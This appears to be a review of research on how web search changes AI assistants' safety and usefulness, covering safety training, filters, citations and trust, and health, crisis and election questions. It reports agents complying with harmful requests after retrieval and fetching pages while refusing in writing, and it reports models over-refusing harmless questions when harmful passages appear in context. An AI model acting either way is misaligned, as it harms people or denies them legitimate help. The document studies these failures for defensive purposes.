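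COMPASS corrects individual steps. It generates runs in which an agent complies with a harmful request, finds the first risky step in each run, and trains the agent to prefer a safer action there. Average harm was 18.0% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama, and COMPASS used about an eighth of the computing time that SafeSearch did.

### Safe completion

SafeSearch takes its helpfulness scale from *safe completion*, a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The method trains a model to give the most helpful response that the safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model to either comply or refuse makes its response depend too much on how a user words a request.

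"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" illustrates its approach with a question about the current and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question was technical in tone, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound suspicious. GPT-5 did not give the numbers even for the technical version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, a licensed technician and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

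During training, each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, if helpfulness is multiplied by safety, a fully helpful but clearly unsafe answer scores 1 × 0 = 0. A safe refusal with good alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But a fully helpful answer that is a borderline violation, with a safety score of 0.7, would score 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 and beat both refusals. The method therefore depends on graders who can tell borderline answers from dangerous ones.

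The policy rules out responses that would make harmful action materially easier. It allows a broad account of how thieves steal cars but not detailed instructions. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. On malicious requests, an automated grader also scored the safe-completion model more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition.

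OpenAI has since used safe completion in all its GPT-5 models, according to the system card, *GPT-5*. Research elsewhere has moved in a similar direction. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to keep a model's refusals but add explanations and constructive alternatives.

Search could make these alternatives more useful. For the question about tracking a partner's phone, it could find the current law where the user lives. For the fireworks question, it could find the latest edition of the safety standard and the local authority that issues permits. A model's memory of such details may be out of date.

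There is little evidence yet that search has this benefit. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, turning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a search agent raised the helpfulness of its safe responses by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. But the agent searched an old copy of Wikipedia, which is a poor source for finding a permit office, so the tests could hardly have shown the benefit. Yuan and colleagues don't describe a test with search.

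### Source lists and filters

An operator can also leave the model as it is and restrict what goes in and out. An *approved source list* limits searches to sites that the operator has chosen. It can keep out planted propaganda, and leaving out sites that publish home addresses would make it harder for a user to find the nurse they have been threatening.

A list of approved sites doesn't stop a model from misusing reputable pages. Zhan and colleagues' agents became more harmful even when they could search only Wikipedia, and in Yu and colleagues' tests the Wikipedia agent refused about as often as the web agents. A list also excludes most of the web, including a small museum's own page or the only local paper to report on a planning dispute. It suits a general assistant much less well than a company help desk, where a few hundred pages cover nearly every question.

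A *query filter* blocks unsafe searches, and a *document filter* removes unsafe pages from the results. Neither greatly reduced harmful responses from Zhan and colleagues' Qwen agent, which was trained for accuracy. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, its harmful response rate fell from 36.3% to 31.1% with the query filter and to 35.2% with the document filter. The agent could still write a harmful answer from safe pages or from memory.

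Shen and colleagues found somewhat larger effects with a much bigger model as the filter. Averaged over their two untrained agents and three test sets, harm fell from 39.7% to 32.0% with the query filter and to 33.8% with the document filter. The filters had little effect on factual accuracy, but they made some safe responses less helpful. They also slowed the agents, with runs taking up to 11.6 times as long on one test set.

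A query filter can also fail if it checks each query alone. The man looking for the nurse might search for her name and then her employer, and neither query includes a threat. A shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft may search for common shoplifting methods, which looks suspicious without the original question. Giving the filter the whole conversation should help in both cases, but it takes more computation per search.

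An *output filter* checks the finished response, so it can catch harmful text whatever its source. The one Nawal and colleagues tested removed most of the harm but wrongly flagged more than a fifth of responses based on a page. If the operator blocks everything such a filter flags, users lose many legitimate answers.

Developers can combine these checks. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that checks the user's request, the research plan, the retrieved references and the final report before passing each one on. This can stop harmful material from reaching later stages, but every check adds another chance of blocking something harmless.

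### Deciding before the page arrives

A model could judge a request before it fetches any page that might influence it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested how well models already do this. It paired 296 harmful requests with web addresses and compared each with a harmless request to summarise the same page.

Three commercial models fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the harmless ones. A harmful purpose clearly made them less likely to fetch it, but did not reliably prevent them from doing so. Seven open models fetched it for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests. When they did, an average of 74.5% of their responses were harmful.

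Not fetching doesn't guarantee a safe response either. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it often answered the rest from memory. Its overall harmful response rate was

$$0.078 \times 100\% + 0.922 \times 64.5\% \approx 67\%$$

A test that counted only responses based on a fetched page would have put its harm rate at 7.8%. By contrast, the two Llama models gave harmful responses only after fetching a page, so stopping the fetch would have helped them much more.

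A written refusal is also weak evidence that a model hasn't fetched the page. When the open models fetched a page for a harmful request, they also refused in writing in the same turn about a third of the time. That may be harmless when the tool only reads a page, but it would do harm if the tool sent a message or made a payment.

Nawal and colleagues then tested which part of a request most affected the decision to fetch a page. Replacing the requested action with something neutral changed the fetch rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for replacing the topic. Six of the seven models almost always fetched the page for protective or educational requests on the same dangerous topic. This is encouraging, because a check based on topic alone would block the shopkeeper. But the replacements also changed how natural and specific the requests sounded, so the harmful action may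 not account for all 19 points.

Training can make models fetch less often for harmful requests, but it sometimes also stops them from fetching for harmless ones. After training on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, three models fetched for harmful requests 20 to 62 percentage points less often and still fetched for at least 94.9% of harmless ones. Two others stopped fetching for harmless requests altogether. Each model had only one training run, so better settings might avoid this.

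Changes outside training help only partly. Safety warnings in the prompt or the tool description reduced harmful fetches by 14 points on average. In Nawal and colleagues' earlier study, fetching the page and answering in separate steps removed about a quarter of the added harm.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two open models harmless questions along with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. One question, about how doctors evaluate chest pain, came with two ordinary medical passages and a third about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

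Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose, and most often on chemistry questions. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled its refusal rate.

The 53.4% figure probably overstates the problem. The prompt restricted the models to the supplied passages, and some sets contained only harmful text that couldn't answer the question. A model that reported this may have been following instructions rather than refusing on safety grounds. The mixtures were also artificial, and an ordinary search about chest pain is unlikely to return instructions for forgery. Still, the large difference between the models suggests that safety training affects how they respond to such passages.

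This result and the finding that retrieved pages weaken refusals can both be true if a model judges the request and the pages together. A respectable page can make a harmful request look like a summarising task, and a harmful passage can make a medical question look dangerous. If so, a model that judged the user's request separately from the pages would make fewer errors of both kinds, though none of these studies tests that directly.

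Maskey and colleagues' own remedy changes the numbers inside the network as the model writes, moving them towards the pattern it produces when it answers harmless questions normally. This reduced refusals to 4.3% for Llama and 0% for Qwen. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so the improvement is likely to be smaller on new questions. Pushing a model towards answering also risks making it answer harmful questions, and their main results don't show whether the models still refused those.

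Adding warnings to the retrieved text could worsen over-refusal. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026), a study of an assistant for a device that records brain activity, found slightly fewer safe responses with the fullest set of background documents than with a smaller set. It suggests extra restrictions as one possible cause, but irrelevant material or chance could also explain the difference.

### Safety tests with search switched on

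Finding out whether any of these measures works in a commercial assistant requires testing the assistant with search on. Such tests are easiest to identify for products built around browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes safety testing before the launch of a model that carries out long web searches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card compares the factual errors of a product that can always browse with those of o3 with browsing enabled.

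The system cards for general models are less clear. The safety and robustness headings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover disallowed content, images, mental health, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not search. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) organises its tests by risk, such as malicious use and loss of control. These outlines don't show whether the models could search during the tests. The most informative test would run the same requests with search on and off, and compare how often the model responds harmfully and how often it refuses harmless requests.

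Outside groups can test the finished product. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) assessed Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode between 19 May and 1 July, using accounts set up as children's. Such tests cover the search results and any filters that real users get, but they can't isolate the effect of search without a comparison version that answers from memory. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports that Google has challenged the assessment, and that families and schools have no dedicated setting to turn off the generated answers and keep the ordinary search results.

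## How searching changes the conversation for the person asking

A search can give someone a current answer and a link to check when the model could otherwise offer only a guess or an "I don't know."

People value search most when they want facts. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better response. In one test, a Gemini model without search competed against models with search. The models with search won 126 votes and Gemini won 90, with 99 ties, and their lead was clearest on factual questions.

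In a second test, on a general chat site, visitors compared answers from the same Gemini model with and without access to search, with citations hidden. They declared 245 ties, chose the version with search 143 times and chose the other 156 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. They still preferred the version with search for looking up facts. Most comparisons of creative writing ended in ties, so access to search did no obvious harm there. But the model may not have searched on every prompt, so the ties are weak evidence about the effect of searching itself.

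Even on a site devoted to search, people asked for a simple fact in only 19.3% of prompts. In the rest, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations and help with writing.

### Waiting and reading

Searching also makes people wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. They used delays caused by busy servers, which were unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance that a visitor would ask a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Judging by their figures, a little over a fifth of visitors normally asked one.

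If a search delay has the same effect, a search that lengthens the wait from 5 to 20 seconds would lower that chance by about 2.6 points. The effect could be smaller when people can see why they are waiting. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buell and Norton (2011) on simulated travel sites, where users valued the service more if they watched it search during the wait than if the same results appeared at once. They also cite a laboratory study in which people who waited 2 seconds for a chatbot's answer rated it less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. People may therefore give an answer some credit for effort when they see a search, even if the search found nothing useful.

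Delay seems to do more damage in free-flowing conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made people feel less engaged, more uncomfortable and less willing to talk to the agent again.

An answer based on several pages can also grow long, because each page has material to include. Voters on Search Arena generally preferred longer responses, but this preference was about half as strong for factual questions. In the tests by Amani and colleagues, searching made Claude's responses more complete but less relevant. For someone who wanted one number, the loss of relevance matters more than the added completeness.

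### Do links raise trust?

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran the largest experiment on this question, with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The trust score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group of 785 saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

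Links raised trust by 0.091 points, a small effect. The main analysis overstates the certainty of this result because it treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and an effect this large appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

The study is better known for its finding that bad links raise trust as much as good ones, but its data don't settle whether they do. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the margin of error allows a fall of about 0.05, or half of what links had added. The estimate for irrelevant links alone is so imprecise that they might have cancelled the whole gain.

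The text of the answers also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that readers seldom react to a bad link, but not whether a bad link makes them believe a false answer. Readers with links spent about six seconds longer on each page, apparently without noticing the problem.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions each and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random pages from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations earned no more trust than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

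That last result suggests people can tell the difference, but the result is hard to explain. Citations appeared only as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the address, which they did for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. Most people who received random citations therefore had no way of knowing they were random, so some of the gap may come from chance differences between the groups.

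### More citations, more votes

Votes on Search Arena suggest that people also prefer answers with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues used a standard model of paired contests, in which the chance that response A beats response B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here *s* is each model's general strength, *d* is A's lead in citations on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly that lead is associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The value of β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. When two models are equally strong, the one with a one-unit lead in either kind of citation has a 57% chance of winning.

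Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because nobody varied the citations while keeping the text the same. A response with many citations may be better in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting their claims, and a voter might reasonably accept that.

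Votes are a poor test of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the same stored answers won 57% of visitors' decisive votes when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Visitors also called the text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

### How often people open the links

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

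The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the overviews in April, after the visits, and recorded at most three links from each. People may also open links more often in a chatbot, where they have asked a full question. Still, these figures come from people browsing as usual, so they are a better guide to ordinary habits than an experiment in which participants know they are rating trust.

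Leaving a link unopened is often sensible, for example when the answer is a well-known fact like the capital of Peru. People also don't always open a link because they doubt the answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked citations tended to trust the answer less. But in the usage logs analyzed in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), people were slightly more likely to open citations in better reports, perhaps because they wanted to read more.

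Page design may also matter. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it inside the answer than when they had to follow a link.

### When people do tell right from wrong

The best evidence that links help people judge answers comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 participants saw difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional assistant. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included clickable sources.

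Sources made participants rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. A fluent explanation may therefore mislead more than a link, because it gives the reader no source to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that citations linking a claim about data to the steps of the analysis made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate.

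These results are compatible with Li and Aral's because the studies set different tasks. Kim and colleagues asked people questions with right answers and gave them sources that could help. Li and Aral asked people for their opinion of a text and supplied links that were mostly sound. People seem able to use sources well when their task rewards checking, but the browsing data suggest that they seldom behave as if theirs does.

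### A linked answer or a hedged one

A citation protects the reader only if it is sound or if someone checks it. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *a* the share of readers inclined to accept it, and *c* the share of those who open the links first. If opening the links always exposes an error, the share of readers who end up believing something false is

$$M = e \times a \times (1-c)$$

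Search can mislead more readers without making answers less accurate, because links make people more likely to accept an answer. In an invented example, a model answers from memory, is wrong 20% of the time and labels its answers as uncertain. If 40% of readers accept them anyway, 8% are misled. Suppose a search then returns poor pages and leaves the error rate at 20%, but the links persuade 90% of readers. If a tenth of those readers check the pages and catch any error, the share misled is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. The search would have to halve the error rate to bring this back to about 8%.

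Hedging also makes readers reject right answers. In the example, only 32% of readers would accept a right answer from memory, compared with 72% for one with a link. The hedged answer is better when believing something false does much more damage than going without an answer.

The experiments support the direction of the effect in this argument more than its size. Li and Aral tested a kind of hedge by highlighting doubtful statements in orange and, in one version, well-supported ones in green. This lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links had raised it. The gap between the two effects is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, far less than the gap between 40% and 90% in the example. Kim and colleagues' result points the other way for people who have a reason to check. None of these experiments compared a linked but weakly supported answer with a hedged one from memory, so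 it is unknown how often the linked answer misleads more people.

### What people learn

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the results support their theory that people risk developing shallower knowledge from summaries, even when the core facts are the same. They attribute this to summaries sparing readers the work of finding and combining sources.

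The effect was also apparent to other people. Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the evaluators found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The study suggests that a student may learn more if the assistant finds three good pages and leaves the reading to them. The same concern applies to answering from memory, since that also gives the student a ready-made summary. PsyPost points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might have read the summaries more closely.

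### A train, a poem and a bereavement

These three exchanges are invented, and the judgements about them are partly inferences from the evidence above.

A woman at a concert asks when the last train home leaves. Without searching, the assistant can give her an old time or tell her to check with the operator, which is honest but leaves her to find the time herself. A search takes a few seconds longer and finds that engineering works have moved the last train earlier, to 22:40, so she can leave in time to catch it. The main risk is that the assistant reads the weekday timetable on a Sunday and links to it, which makes the wrong time look confirmed. The answer should therefore include the date the timetable covers, and it should fit in one sentence. She should still open the link, because checking is quick and a mistake would leave her stranded.

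Another user pastes in a poem about her grandmother's kitchen and asks whether the last verse works. Everything the assistant needs is already in the conversation. A search would bring back general advice on ending poems, and the reply might tell her to "close with a strong image" when the last verse already has one. The reply could also miss that the verse explains what was already clear from the kettle in the second line. A query that quotes the poem would also send her unpublished work to a search company. If she later asks which magazines are accepting poems this month, the assistant should search, then return to the verse if she wants to keep working on it.

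A man writes that his father died on Tuesday and that he keeps picking up the phone to call him. He hasn't asked for information. The assistant can tell him without searching that many bereaved people do this, which might comfort him a little. If it searches and reads several pages on grief, it may produce a list of the stages of grief and a funeral checklist, with citations. He would wait longer for a more impersonal reply. It would be better to acknowledge what he said and perhaps ask what he and his father used to talk about.

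Little of the evidence covers messages like his. Search Arena's request categories include analysis, guidance and creative writing, but none for people who want someone to listen. The case against searching here is mostly common sense, with some support from the finding that delays put people off in free-flowing conversation. If he then asks how soon he has to register the death, the assistant should search, because the deadline depends on where he lives.

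## Health, crisis and election questions

A wrong answer about a severe headache can keep someone away from hospital, and a wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting. In the earlier decision rule, the loss from a wrong response is therefore large for health, crisis and election questions. That justifies a search only if the search makes a good response more likely. Searching usually should improve answers about election rules and sometimes improves answers about medicine, but it has little to offer a person in despair beyond a working helpline number.

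### Health answers from memory

The claim that half of chatbots' health answers are bad comes from an audit published in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat, 19.6% highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer counted as problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly get ineffective treatment or come to harm.

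The audit was a stress test in which the researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as stem cells and nutrition, and wrote prompts to push the models towards it, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A question such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" calls for a list and presupposes that something belongs on it, whereas "Does 5G cause cancer?" gives a model a single claim to reject.

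Both examples come from Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, which lists ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2 among the models tested. These models were old by the time the audit appeared. The researchers say chatbots work from their training data by default, so the results are poor evidence about assistants that search. BMJ Group reports that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that 58% were problematic to any degree. The second version is more likely, because if both were right, none of Grok's answers would have been only somewhat problematic.

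Newer chatbots have done better, though on more ordinary questions. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained inaccurate or misleading information, but none was potentially harmful. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 answers, though two of the five chatbots left out more key information than the others. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the more ordinary questions.

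Invented references are a more persistent problem. No chatbot in the *BMJ Open* audit produced a fully accurate reference list. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18% to 50% of its references and DeepSeek fabricated 10% to 58%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Search is an obvious remedy, since it sharply reduced wrong references in the tests by Fan and colleagues.

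### Good answers that don't reach the patient

Even an accurate model may not help the person who consults it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios involving conditions from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or websites they trusted, above all the National Health Service site.

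When the models received a whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%.

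The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| A relevant condition came up in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from participants leaving out details the model needed, which happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The second drop came from how participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

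The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Command R+ searched the open web before it answered, but its users did no better than users of the other two models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the models differ in other ways too. Still, a search can't reveal a symptom that the user forgot to mention, so an assistant may learn more by asking when a headache began than by searching again.

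Bean and colleagues collected these conversations in 2024 and paid participants £2.25 each to imagine that they were ill. Results might differ for real patients, who have more at stake and can check their own symptoms, and for newer models, which may ask better questions. But higher test scores wouldn't show that the problem has gone away. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its success on a scenario did not predict how well people would do on it.

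### Medical answers with and without sources

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B each answer 200 medical questions twice, once from memory and once with 16 retrieved passages. Half of the questions came from patients and half imitated a US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts then checked the passages and the answers.

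Retrieval lowered the answers' factual accuracy by up to 6% and their completeness by up to 5%. The collection was respectable and included research abstracts, clinical guidelines and textbooks, but only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or three or four out of sixteen. Together, the passages supported only a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. The models were also poor at choosing which passages to use, and more than half of those they cited were irrelevant.

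A good collection is therefore not enough if the search returns the wrong parts of it. Kim, Sohn and colleagues then filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the queries, which raised Llama's scores on two difficult sets of medical questions by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. Both models are old, and the system added passages to every question, needed or not. A current search agent that can reject a bad result and try again may not have the same losses.

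Restricting the sources worked much better in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, 2025). Three Perplexity models answered 130 neurology questions, first using the open web and then using only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists marked the answers without knowing which version they were reading.

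| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

The weakest model gained most from the restriction. When it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or a general health portal, its odds of a better rating halved. The strongest model's ratings didn't depend significantly on its sources. For the two stronger models, the restriction mainly turned incomplete or slightly inaccurate answers into correct ones and barely changed the share that were plainly wrong.

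The test was unusually favorable to restricting the assistant to approved sites, because the questions came from guidelines on those sites. A patient with a numb hand doesn't know whether neurology sites cover the cause, and an assistant restricted to them could miss a problem in the wrist.

Tools for doctors that search only medical literature face a similar trade-off, and comparisons of them disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, one such tool, with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. The share of comparisons OpenEvidence won was higher than the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on source quality.

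Other tests found the opposite. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, reviewers rated the general-purpose ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence and another medical tool. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which slightly older versions of the three general models also beat OpenEvidence.

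The choice of questions may explain part of this. Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, and note that one study with the opposite result used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Each product did better on questions from its own users. On questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. These results don't settle whether a medical assistant should search only the literature.

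### A person in crisis

Suppose someone writes that they can't see a reason to go on. If the assistant searches the web before replying, the search engine will rank pages by how well they match the words, not by whether they are suitable for a person at risk. The results may mix a health service's advice page with news reports, forum posts and song lyrics, and some pages discuss suicide in ways that could make things worse. The search also delays the reply and may send a very private message to an outside company.

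The pages could affect the model's judgement too, since retrieved text made some models in the earlier tests less likely to refuse harmful requests and led others to abandon a correct assessment of risk. It is therefore safer to assess the danger from the conversation before retrieving any pages. If the person asks for ways to harm themselves, the assistant should refuse without searching, and keep talking with them.

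Earlier messages can also change what a question means. A parent who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine needs an accurate figure from a reliable source. If someone who has just said they want to die asks the same question, the assistant should respond to the danger and not look up the number. A system that considers only the latest message when deciding whether to search would treat both cases the same way.

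A lookup can usefully add a way to reach help. Helplines change their numbers and opening hours, and some close, so a model's memory of them can go out of date. A model relying on memory can also give a number for the wrong country. In one medical conversation that Bean and colleagues examined, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then Triple Zero, the Australian emergency service, although the participants lived in the UK, where the emergency number is 999.

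An open-web search wouldn't reliably prevent that mistake, because a query for an emergency number can return any country's number if it doesn't name the country. It can also return an old number, which may remain on other websites long after the service has changed it. The assistant needs to know where the person is, either from their settings or by asking. It could then use a short list of services, with their hours and whether they accept texts, that the developer has checked and keeps up to date.

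An assistant that looks up a crisis line should still reply to what the person said, because a message that contains only a phone number may feel like a dismissal to someone who has just confided in it. In the same message, the assistant can acknowledge what the person wrote, ask directly whether they are in danger now, and give the number, which is the only part that requires a source.

The case for this approach rests more on reasoning than on trials. Researchers can't ethically assign people in danger to a reply they expect to be worse, so they rely heavily on written scenarios and simulated users. Both call for caution, because the simulated patients in the medical study poorly predicted what real people did.

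### Election dates and rules

Questions about how to vote are well suited to search. They usually have one right answer, an official body publishes it, and it can change between elections. Without search, a model may give the last election's deadline as if it were current.

A search can return official guidance that doesn't apply to the voter who asked. In May 2026, people voting in person in England's local elections needed photo identification, while people voting for the Scottish Parliament did not. An assistant that found the English guidance could tell a Scottish voter to bring a passport, and she might stay at home if she didn't have one. This type of error was among the more common in Full Fact's daily tests.

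A useful answer therefore names the place and the election it applies to, and links to the electoral authority's page. If the assistant doesn't know where the user votes, it should ask. It also has to check the date on an official page, because authorities may leave guidance for past elections online.

Questions about results and candidates are harder. On election night, a correct count can be out of date within minutes, so the answer should give the time of the count and call it provisional. An official election site can be used to confirm when the polls close but not what a candidate said at a rally, and a rumour about a candidate may have little reliable coverage, as with the invented remark attributed to the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu.

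### Answering, redirecting or declining

Companies have tried different policies for election questions. Before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT directed people who asked certain questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer and suggested Google Search instead, which left users to choose among the results.

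The argument for not answering election questions is that a voter can't undo a missed deadline, and one widely used assistant could give the same wrong date to thousands of people. Users can also click through to a reliable source, so they lose little. The usual counterargument is that people who don't get an answer will turn to a less reliable source.

The choice depends on how many people follow the link. Let *e* be the chance that the assistant's own answer is wrong, *f* the share of redirected people who open the official page, and *w* the chance that the others pick up a wrong answer elsewhere. If the official page is always right and people believe what they find, redirecting misleads fewer people when

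$$(1-f)\,w < e, \quad\text{or}\quad f > 1 - \frac{e}{w}$$

In a hypothetical case where the official page is always right, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and people who don't open the page use other sources that are wrong 10% of the time, more than half of the people must open the page for redirecting them to be better than answering. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1%, more than 90% must open it. A policy of redirecting people that made sense for an unreliable assistant can therefore do harm once the assistant improves. Declining without a link is worse than redirecting, because fewer people will find the official page on their own.

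Research on ordinary browsing is little help in estimating *f*. People rarely opened the sources in Google's AI Overviews, but they already had an answer. If an assistant refers someone to an official site instead of answering, that person has a much stronger reason to open it.

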